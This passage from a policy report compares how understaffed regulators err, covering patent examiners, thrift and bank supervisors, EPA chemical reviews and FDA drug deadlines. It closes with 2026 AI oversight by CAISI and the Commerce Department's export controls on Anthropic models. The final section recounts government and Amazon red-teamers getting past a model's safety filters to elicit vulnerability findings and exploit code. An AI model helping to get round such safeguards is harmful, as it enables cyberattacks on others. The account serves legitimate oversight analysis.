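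On a fixed budget, more time per application also means fewer decisions. If an agency has a budget *R*, pays *h* for an hour of work and spends *a* hours on each application, it can process at most *R*/(*a* × *h*) applications. Doubling *a* halves that maximum. Frakes and Wasserman suspected that the patent office favours speed because everyone can see a backlog, while few people notice a badly examined patent. In 2008 the office called reducing the backlog and the waiting time its "biggest challenge".

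Unlike a patent office, a regulator with a few large applicants would have no stream of small files and probably no quota to meet every two weeks, and a team could spend months on one application. For such an agency, the burden of proof matters more than the exact percentages. Patent examiners who run out of time must approve, because by law they have to justify a refusal. If the applicant had to prove its case, the same lack of time could lead to refusals or a longer queue. A court can also invalidate a bad patent later, so a wrongful approval is less serious than it would be for an oil well.

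### Examiners who go to work for the applicants' lawyers

Capture could also explain why examiners approve too many applications. Many examiners leave for law firms that write and argue for patent applications, where the pay is better. These firms advertise how many former examiners they employ. An examiner also knows which firm is handling each application, because the firm's name and address are on the cover page of every letter she sends.

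Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. They found that examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to their future employers. The result held when they compared an examiner's decisions on her future employer's applications with her decisions on other applicants', and allowed for the firm's usual success rate.

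Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners favoured firms they hoped to work for or just thought highly of the firms they later joined. They looked at firms that an examiner might have wanted to work for but never joined. Grant rates were 6.2 to 11 percent higher for firms in the same ZIP code as the one that eventually hired the examiner. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Those who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions, which is hard to explain if examiners were only recognizing good work.

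The favoured patents were probably worse. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often, and citations are a common though imperfect measure of a patent's importance. Tabakovic and Wollmann reported in their appendix that examiners also struck out 1.42 fewer claims for their future employers, which left those firms with broader rights. However, some of the appendix estimates depend on a few extreme cases.

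This is strong evidence of bias, but it does not replace lack of time as an explanation. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how an examiner treated one firm compared with others, whereas Frakes and Wasserman measured how she treated all applicants before and after her time per application fell. Most examiners who leave for law firms do so after only a few years, yet grant rates kept rising up to GS-14, where people often stay for many years. Job-seeking could explain that pattern only if examiners wanted to leave more after every promotion.

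Lack of time may make favouritism easier. A supervisor must approve a junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann described this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". Supervisors have their own applications to examine, and sending work back lowers the output the office judges them on. Examiners can also hand in many cases at once at the end of a reporting period, when nobody has time to read them all.

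Tabakovic and Wollmann had no evidence of explicit deals, and they warned that banning examiners from joining these firms could keep talented people out of the patent office. The hope of a better job may also make examiners work harder.

Results from other agencies differ. Tabakovic and Wollmann cited earlier research that found law firms defending companies against the SEC tended to hire its tougher lawyers. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) concluded that the merits of such moves vary by agency.

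The patent result may understate the danger in a concentrated industry. A patent examiner has many possible employers, and most of the applications she sees come from firms she will never join. If an industry has only five large firms, most of a regulator's specialists will regularly judge a company they might like to work for.

### The supervisors who would not move to Dallas

Patent examiners decide whether to approve applications, while bank supervisors mostly watch firms that are already operating, as the SEC did with Madoff. A shortage of supervisors can therefore change what the firms do as well as what the supervisors notice.

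Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, take deposits and have traditionally lent the money to home buyers. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The one in Little Rock covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Texans had wanted its headquarters in Dallas since the 1950s. It moved there in 1983, officially because Dallas had a better airport, after the death of a powerful Arkansas senator had weakened the opposition.

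The move took place within months, and the bank offered its staff little help with relocating. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 quit. Nearly all of the 11 who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Two field agents were left to split the oversight of almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Hiring was slow, partly because the Reagan administration ordered staff cuts at the end of that year. Examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent, and many lasted less than a day.

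Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the resignations as a natural experiment. They compared federally chartered thrifts in the five states with those in the rest of the contiguous United States, which followed the same federal rules but whose supervisors had not quit. They repeated the comparison using only thrifts in the neighbouring Atlanta district, and again using individually matched thrifts. Congress had recently allowed thrifts to make more commercial property and construction loans, which few of their managers understood. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore measured risk by the share of a thrift's assets in these loans and in subsidiaries that could do business the thrift itself could not.

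Before the move, this share had followed the same trend in both groups. Afterwards it rose by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the five states than elsewhere, and the difference was more than 7 points at the end of 1985. Thrifts there also grew 15 to 21 percent more than others. Their reported capital, which absorbs losses, looked slightly better, but only because they used more accounting devices. Their core capital fell by about 1 percent of assets.

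In early 1986 the other eleven districts sent 250 people to the Dallas district for six weeks. They carried out more than three times as many examinations as the district had in all of 1985, and the authorities sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. The additional risk-taking stopped when the visitors arrived. They knew nothing about the local thrifts beyond what was in the files, so their presence must have mattered more than long familiarity with the firms.

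Many thrifts then failed across the country. To estimate how many failures the resignations had caused, Kandrac and Schlusche measured how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure in other districts, then applied the result to the extra risk in the five states. They attributed about 24 additional failures, costing the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion, to the lack of supervision. Both figures are rough because they depend on a series of estimates.

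Failures in the district also cost more than failures elsewhere, by about 30 percentage points of the thrift's assets after adjusting for local conditions and the state of each thrift. One reason is that regulators were slow to close thrifts that had no hope of recovering. Failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been short of the required capital a year earlier. In the published version of their paper (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche again named delay as a cause of the higher costs.

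The falling price of oil is an unlikely explanation for the extra risk-taking, even though Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Kandrac and Schlusche found almost the same effect when they left out Texas, whose thrifts were notorious for reckless property lending. They also compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which produced about as little oil but belonged to a different district, and found that the Arkansas thrifts took more risk. Ordinary commercial banks in the five states, which had the same customers but different supervisors, showed no increase in risk-taking. The evidence still comes from one district at one time, just after Congress had allowed thrifts to make riskier investments.

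Few regulators lose three-quarters of a division in one summer, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what happens at an agency that is only 20 percent below strength. But a small agency is more vulnerable to this kind of loss, because a few resignations could remove most of the people who understand a particular firm. The Dallas bank lost both staff time and expertise, and the expertise took longer to replace. In fiscal 1984, the share of trainees among its examiners was about twice the national figure.

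### How supervisors ration their hours

More ordinary shortages force a supervisor to choose which firms to watch. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, studied this choice using records of the hours that Federal Reserve staff spent on each bank holding company, a firm that owns one or more banks. In their model, the probability that a bank gets into trouble next year is

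Φ((ρ − γ*s*) / σ)

where ρ is the bank's riskiness, *s* is the intensity of supervision, γ is how effective supervision is and σ is the size of the random shocks that may hit the bank. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. More supervision makes the number in brackets smaller, and trouble becomes less likely.

Supervisors give more hours to banks they already consider risky, so Eisenbach and colleagues looked for differences in hours that had other causes. For example, a bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more, and some small, healthy banks get a full examination only every other year.

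They estimated that doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank cuts its chance of failing or receiving a failing rating in the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. For the banks with the worst ratings, the reduction was 8 points. The Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half after the 2008 financial crisis. They estimated from their model that if it had had those extra staff in 2007, about 10 percent fewer banks would have got into trouble during the crisis and its immediate aftermath.

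Supervisors also shifted attention to the largest banks after 2008. Risk fell at those banks but rose by more at the small ones, so the average bank became riskier. The shift may still have been sensible, because the failure of a very large bank can damage the whole economy. Eisenbach and colleagues also found that supervisors spent more than three times as many hours on the riskiest banks as on the safest, but still fewer than the model would recommend.

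These estimates assume that supervisors deliberately divide their time to reduce trouble, giving some banks more weight than others. Much of this research also comes from economists at the Federal Reserve, itself a bank supervisor, but more than one team supports the broad finding. Hirtle and Kovner's (2020) literature review, *Bank Supervision*, concluded that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, and that researchers agree less about its costs.

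The most useful result for a regulator with a few large firms is Eisenbach and colleagues' estimate that a bank 10 percent larger needs only about 6 percent more supervision to achieve the same effect. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with similar banks that were not the largest in theirs. Those that were the largest in their district got more attention from supervisors, and their loans were less risky, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. A small staff may therefore achieve a good deal if it has only a few firms to watch. But bank supervisors have decades of practice and standard accounts to read, and an agency overseeing a new technology would have neither. Trouble at one firm could also take up all of its staff's time.

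*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), a more recent study, shows that early judgements can last when supervisors are short of time. It uses confidential records of US commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. Some banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and the federal ones are usually stricter. Which kind a bank had at the start of the 2008 crisis was largely a matter of chance, but it affected the bank for years, because supervisors became so busy that they spent most of their time on banks they had already identified as troubled. A bank that began with a lenient examiner was therefore likely to escape close attention for longer.

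Correia and colleagues measured the effects of strictness rather than of workload. Banks that happened to get strict supervision were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, when the average failure rate was 3.4 percent, mainly because supervisors closed unsound banks that more lenient colleagues would have kept open. Among banks that failed, those under strict supervision closed about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund less. But strict supervision also led banks to cut back every kind of lending, including business loans, which had defaulted less often than other loans in the crisis.

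## Medicines and new chemicals: when a short-staffed regulator delays instead

Lack of time pushes patent examiners towards approval, but it delays new medicines and chemicals. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and since 2016 companies have not been able to make a new chemical until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reaches a decision.

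### An office with too many applications

A hypothetical example shows how much the default rule matters. Suppose an office has 200 staff hours a month and needs 3 hours to approve a sound application and 20 to write a refusal that will survive an appeal. One application in ten is defective.

In a month with 40 applications, the office needs 108 hours for the 36 sound ones and 80 hours to refuse the other four, and it can manage that total of 188 hours. If 60 arrive, it needs 162 hours for the 54 sound ones and 120 hours to refuse the other six, or 282 hours in all.

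If applications are approved automatically when the office doesn't respond, the office can stay within its budget by refusing one defective application and approving the other five at 3 hours each. No queue forms and no applicant complains. If applications need the office's explicit approval, it can refuse all six defective ones and spend the remaining 80 hours approving 26 sound ones, while the other 28 wait.

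| With 60 applications | Silence means approval | Silence means no |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, approved | 54 | 26 |
| Sound, waiting | 0 | 28 |
| Defective, approved | 5 | 0 |
| Defective, refused | 1 | 6 |
| Hours used | 197 | 198 |

If the office receives 60 applications a month, after a year it will either have let through 60 defective products or have 336 sound ones waiting in its queue.

The example assumes that staff can recognize a defect within three hours, so they lack time but not expertise. It also assumes that nobody works overtime and that the office opens every file. When silence means approval, the office would stop more bad products by leaving 20 applications unread and reviewing the other 40 properly than by looking quickly at all 60. The 40 reviews would take 188 hours and on average catch four of the six defective applications, but few managers would want to defend this policy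 in public.

The result is most sensitive to how long a refusal takes. Suppose the applicant had to prove that its product was safe, and the office could refuse in 5 hours by pointing to a gap in the evidence. Sixty applications would then take 192 hours, and the office could decide all of them correctly under either default. Cutting refusals to 5 hours would achieve as much as adding 82 staff hours a month.

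When applicants can't proceed without approval, an office can also avoid refusing anything. It could spend 3 hours on each of the 60 files, or 180 hours in total, approving the 54 sound ones and leaving the six defective ones undecided. Those six applicants would have neither permission nor a refusal to appeal. EPA's record on new chemicals looks a little like this.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

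Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must generally send EPA a "pre-manufacture notice" before it makes or imports a new chemical. Originally, the company could start production 90 days later unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Since Congress changed the law on June 22, 2016, EPA must make a formal finding about the risk of each new chemical, and impose any restrictions that follow from it, before production can begin. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the two rules in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023).

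According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, before the change the agency made a formal finding on only about 20 percent of submissions and dropped the rest from review, which let the companies go ahead. By September 2004 it had received 32,559 pre-manufacture notices. About 10 percent had led to restrictions, extra testing or a withdrawal "in the face of regulation", according to EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments*. The largest group was the 1,662 notices that companies withdrew when they expected EPA to act. EPA also issued 1,280 orders setting conditions on production.

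EPA decided on 1,201 pre-manufacture notices from June 2016 to May 2022, according to GAO. It allowed 533 of the chemicals (44 percent) without restrictions and 655 with restrictions, held back 13 until the company supplied more information, and banned none. Companies withdrew another 380 notices, a total that includes two smaller categories of notice.

The share of new chemicals that met some resistance therefore rose from about a tenth to more than half. The default rule cannot explain the whole increase. Congress also began requiring EPA to issue an order when it finds that a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, so reviewers would probably have restricted more chemicals even with unlimited staff.

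Reviews also became slow. From 2017 to 2022, EPA typically completed fewer than 10 percent of its pre-manufacture reviews within 90 days. In each of those years, more than half took over 180 days. In May 2022 the agency was still working on a tenth of the notices it had received in 2018.

EPA disputes that it missed these deadlines, because a company may agree to suspend the 90-day clock and almost every company with a late review had done so. That consent probably means little, since a company that refuses may get a decision based on an incomplete file, and EPA must restrict the chemical if it cannot rule out a risk.

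Part of the backlog came from the rule change. EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016) noted that several hundred chemicals were already under review when the new law took effect, on the day the president signed it. The American Chemistry Council, an industry lobby group, says EPA had to restart 337 reviews.

### Chemicals already on the market

The EPA office that reviews new chemicals also evaluates existing ones, but companies may keep selling those until EPA restricts them.

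In December 2016 EPA began evaluating ten existing chemicals, including asbestos and the solvent methylene chloride. It finished nine of the ten evaluations late and concluded that all ten chemicals posed an unreasonable risk. The law then gave it one year to propose a rule for each. By February 2023 it had proposed one rule, four months late, for the form of asbestos still in use. EPA issued a methylene chloride rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in September 2026, along with the risk finding it was based on (National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026*).

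The same understaffed office, working under one law in the same years, thus kept new chemicals off the market while leaving ten on it that it had judged dangerous. This is the clearest evidence in either case that the default rule determines which kind of mistake a staff shortage produces. The comparison is imperfect because a rule for a chemical used across the country is harder to write than a decision about one company's product, and because some of the delay came from a court ruling and from EPA's decision to reopen finished evaluations.

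A slow review of a new chemical can also prolong the use of a riskier old one. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace. An EPA assistant administrator agreed only that companies sometimes design new chemicals to replace riskier ones.

### Too few staff or poor management?

EPA blames the delays on a lack of resources. In fiscal 2022 the office had the equivalent of 305 full-time staff and estimated that it needed 374. The division for new chemicals was even more short-staffed. In June 2022 it had two human health assessors, the specialists who judge whether a chemical could make people ill, and hoped to have about 11. A reorganization in 2020 had moved about 15 percent of the people who reviewed new chemicals to work on existing ones. New recruits needed long training from the senior staff who were also supposed to clear the queue.

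Companies caused some of the delay by sending information late, which forced EPA to redo its risk assessments. The agency studied 94 such reviews and found that staff had sometimes reworked a single review several times, adding months.

GAO accepted that EPA was short of staff but also blamed the agency's planning. In *New Chemicals Program* (2025), it found that the division did not follow most of 13 standard practices for managing a federal programme. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 complained of delays, which they attributed to too few staff, reviewers without enough expertise, and other causes. Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, summarised the dispute: GAO faulted the lack of a standard review process, while EPA pointed to its staffing.

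In fiscal 2025 EPA made about as many formal findings on new chemicals as it did in a typical year before the 2016 law. The agency's strongest argument is that the law meant "about a fivefold increase" in its workload, a figure that Mondaq's *EPA's FY 2026 Top Management Challenges* repeats. Formal findings went from 20 percent of notices to all of them, but companies now send far fewer notices. They filed about 570 to 660 a year in fiscal 2010 to 2015, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, and a fifth of that is roughly 115 to 130 formal findings a year. In fiscal 2025 EPA received 154 pre-manufacture notices and made 114 determinations, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported in *B&C's 2026 Forecast* (2026).

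This does not prove that the office was inefficient, because staff could previously drop most notices early and must now take each one to a conclusion. The delays may also have partly caused the decline in notices. Eleven of GAO's 19 manufacturers said the process had harmed relations with their customers, and six said it favoured existing chemicals over new ones. A company that has been through a two-year review may not propose its next chemical, and backlog statistics would not include that chemical.

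The situation in 2026 is only slightly better. EPA froze hiring in 2025, and every division of the office lost its director, deputy director or both that year. Scientists from the agency's research office moved over to help, but Bergeson & Campbell had seen no improvement in the pace of decisions by January 2026. On June 1 the backlog was 571 submissions of all types, down from 584 in January, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). An undated count by the American Chemistry Council lists 453 new chemicals under review, including 416 past the 90-day limit and 307 that have been under review for more than a year.

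### Deadlines for new medicines

Drug law had changed its default in the same way half a century earlier. Under a 1938 statute, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children born in other countries. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's approval before any new drug could go on sale.

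In the 1970s critics complained of a "drug lag" between the United States and Europe, and in 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. The average FDA review took 33 months in 1991.

Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies would pay fees to fund more FDA reviewers, and the agency would commit to deadlines. The standard deadline was originally 12 months. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Congress shortened it to 10 months in 1997 and left the priority-drug deadline at six. The FDA agreed to decide 90 percent of applications on time, and the average review fell to 19 months by 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

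The FDA's deadlines may favour approval in practice, even though the agency can meet them by rejecting a drug and missing one does not approve the drug automatically. A reviewer with an unresolved doubt on the last day must either drop it or put it in writing to a company that has waited for months. Congress also has to renew the fee programme every five years, and an agency that kept missing its targets would negotiate from a weak position. Opponents of the 1992 law warned that the fees would make the FDA too dependent on drug companies.

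In *Drug-review deadlines and safety problems* (2008), political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the deadlines had made approvals less safe. They used approval times for every drug with a new active ingredient that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Once the deadlines existed, approvals clustered in the weeks just before them.

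The team then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company would later withdraw the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the pre-deadline group. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label, were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates are very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn or given these warnings. For withdrawals, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

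FDA officials wrote to the journal that published the study, arguing that the dataset contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the conclusion. The authors replied that they had corrected the data and rerun the analysis, and that drugs approved just before a deadline still had more safety problems. The FDA's objection was reasonable because moving a handful of drugs across the two-month cutoff could change results based on so few withdrawals. Carpenter and three co-authors found the same pattern in a fuller analysis in 2012, but no independent team was involved.

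Drugs that missed the deadline turned out better than those approved just before it, most likely because extra time helped reviewers deal with the difficult cases. Reviewers may leave the most doubtful drugs until the last moment, but if that explained the problems, drugs that missed the deadline should have turned out at least as badly, because they presumably raised the hardest questions. This comparison cannot rule out other differences between the groups.

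The drug study adds to the research on patent examiners' hours because it suggests that a fixed deadline can weaken the hardest reviews even at an agency whose resources are growing, and even when a drug can't be sold until the agency approves it. The FDA's fees paid for more reviewers, so the agency was gaining staff when the bunching appeared.

### Who gets the blame

When an official approves a dangerous drug, the people it harms eventually become known. *News Briefs*, a digest for clinicians, lists four drugs that the FDA approved at the deadline and that later left the market. They include the painkiller Vioxx, withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the diabetes drug Rezulin, withdrawn in 2000 because of liver problems. Congress can hold hearings about such a case, and lawyers can find the patients who were harmed.

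When a regulator wrongly refuses a drug, people also die, but from the disease they already had. Their families usually don't know that a treatment was waiting for approval, and nobody can be sure which patients it would have saved. The economist Milton Friedman argued that this would lead even a well-meaning FDA official to reject or postpone many good drugs.

The argument about incentives is good, but it holds only under two conditions. People must be able to trace the harm to the product quickly enough for the official to suffer for it, and those who lose from delay must be scattered or unaware. The second condition did not hold for AIDS patients in the 1980s, who knew their diagnosis and which drugs were in trials, and who organized, which helped make delay damaging for the FDA. The first did not hold for offshore drilling before 2010. Careless approvals seldom had consequences until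 the Macondo blowout, after which the same office slowed down.

Chemicals meet the conditions poorly. A worker who develops cancer twenty years after handling a solvent has probably handled dozens of others, and may never learn what caused the illness. The manufacturer, however, knows which product is late and what the delay costs. Lobbying is therefore likely to affect chemical reviews more than drug reviews.

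EPA's decisions seem to have followed politics. Scott Pruitt, whom President Trump appointed to run the agency in 2017, made clearing the backlog a priority, saying that quick reviews would ["support jobs and our economy"](EPA).

 The agency credited its progress to changes such as reviewing similar chemicals together. GAO's figures show what happened to the decisions themselves.

| Year | Pre-manufacture notices decided | Allowed without restrictions | Requests for exemption denied |
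|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 12% | 60 of 362 |
| 2018 | 207 | 27% | 1 of 273 |
| 2019 | 292 | 82% | 1 of 258 |
| 2020 | 237 | 55% | 2 of 204 |
| 2021 | 85 | 42% | 64 of 216 |

The exemptions in the last column excuse a company from full review, mostly because it plans to make only a small quantity. Denials almost stopped in 2018 and resumed in 2021, the year a new administration took office. The law didn't change, and the office had about 300 staff in 2018 and 305 in 2022, so staffing probably doesn't explain the shift. The mix of chemicals may have varied, however, and the "without restrictions" group includes some for which EPA separately required notice before certain new uses. Political pressure seems to have affected EPA's decisions more than its speed, since even in 2019 it finished only 14 percent of its reviews within 90 days.

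Pressure for faster reviews does not always change their findings. The second Trump administration has made speed a priority, yet in the first half of 2026 EPA found only 13 chemicals or microorganisms "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. In every other review it completed, it found that there might be such a risk. Fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason, because environmental groups can sue over an approval before anyone falls ill. In August 2026 two of them went to court over EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors, as Bergeson (2026) reported in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*.

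Manufacturers have been publicizing the harm caused by delay. The day before Earthjustice announced that lawsuit, the trade association SOCMA (2026) published a survey in which 70 percent of respondents said they had cancelled projects because of regulatory delays. The figure comes from companies that want the law changed, and no matching survey can count the workers who avoided an illness because a chemical stayed off the market.

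SOCMA timed the survey to influence Congress, which was deciding whether to renew EPA's power to charge companies for reviews. Republican drafts in both chambers would have sped up some reviews and limited suspensions of the 90-day clock, according to Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). With elections approaching, Congress put off the changes and extended the fees only until December 11, 2026 (National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). If Congress later limits suspensions without paying for more reviewers, EPA staff will face deadlines like those of FDA reviewers, with less money to meet them.

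## AI oversight in 2026: the US Commerce Department and the EU AI Office

Neither American nor European law requires a company to get permission before releasing an AI model. Like a chemical already on the market, a model stays available until officials act. In June 2026 US officials acted twice, keeping new models by Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, from most customers for less than three weeks before letting both companies go ahead. In August the European Commission gained the power to fine developers and order their models off the market, but it had only about 35 people to supervise the most capable models.

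### A small office that tests models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models for the US government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. It still had that name during the events of summer 2026, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence that autumn.

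Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the year's total at about $15 million, because the office can also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It adds that the equivalent British body has more than three times as many staff, so CAISI probably has a few dozen people.

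Those people seem well qualified. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's research on getting models to do what people intend. Replacing them could be hard. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House science committee in July that such specialists could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted them to come for "tours of duty". Short stays would keep the office's knowledge up to date. But testers would then be judging companies they might soon want to work for, and the prospect of such jobs seems to have made some patent examiners more lenient.

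CAISI cannot demand access to models, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Nobody in government or industry has to act on its findings. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers looked for ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic showed the testers the filters' scores, which helped them refine their attacks, and the two sides were in touch daily at critical stages.

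CAISI's testing is a real check because its staff try to break the product themselves, whereas MMS staff did not review BP's pressure charts. But CAISI depends on the access the developer gives it, and a developer that dislikes the results can end the arrangement.

CAISI had lost political support before the summer. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

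### The June executive order

That instruction came days after President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models, under which developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to outside partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

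Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the central technical decision of which models are powerful enough to count, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not mention CAISI, though the agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. It expressly does not authorize any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

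### The order against Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations to defend computer systems.

Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the White House he was worried that people could bypass Fable's filters, according to Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. Someone familiar with Amazon's side of the discussions said the administration had asked the company for feedback. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

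On the morning of June 12, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles met other senior officials to discuss the problem. Tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not change their minds. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official later told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

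At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals anywhere from using either model without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, as Anthropic complained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company thought the weakness was too narrow to justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a process set out in law.

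Anthropic later tried the same tasks on older and weaker models, some from other companies, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many of them found the same vulnerabilities and all of them could write the same demonstration. Dozens of cybersecurity leaders also questioned the government's concerns, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but Amazon had invested in Anthropic and had little to gain from a false alarm. Without the government's own test results, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a wrongful refusal.

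The Trump administration acted within about a day of a single warning from Jassy, whereas the SEC missed Madoff's fraud for 16 years despite repeated complaints. Jassy runs one of the world's largest companies and could take his concern straight to the White House. Harry Markopolos, who warned the SEC about Madoff, was an obscure analyst accusing an eminent man. In both cases, the standing of the people involved may have counted for more than the technical evidence.

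### Who made the decision

Lutnick signed the letter, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, Wiles, several business leaders and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Lutnick seems to have mattered less. Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources and on Politico's reporting, and it is sympathetic to CAISI, but official testimony is consistent with it. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a formal review and that the law did not require one.

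CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before Anthropic switched it off. Transformer concludes that their evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The government had people who could judge Amazon's claim, but they did not make the decision. The SEC also failed to use technical evidence in the Madoff case, but that was because nobody with enough market experience looked at his trades.

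### What changed before the models returned

Bessent and Wiles, who had attended the Friday meeting, pressed the Commerce Department to find a way to restore access. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported that Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26 allowing certain organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

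The underlying model was unchanged, but Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's output. The company says it blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work, which was part of the tradeoff for ending the government's refusal.

Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

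- earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers
- prompt warnings about serious ways round its safeguards
- teams and computing power for joint research and government testing
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

These would let officials check more, but would also make the testers more dependent on the company, because an office with CAISI's budget would use Anthropic's computers and learn about the model from Anthropic's engineers. Some MMS inspectors similarly relied on oil company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting. CAISI's staff know far more about their subject than those inspectors did, so the risk is smaller, but it would grow if CAISI's staff left.

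According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said the controls were withdrawn because of his bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion risk is the risk that the models might reach people the government wants to keep them from, such as foreign military intelligence services. His wording suggests that the risk had fallen, but doesn't show by how much or why.

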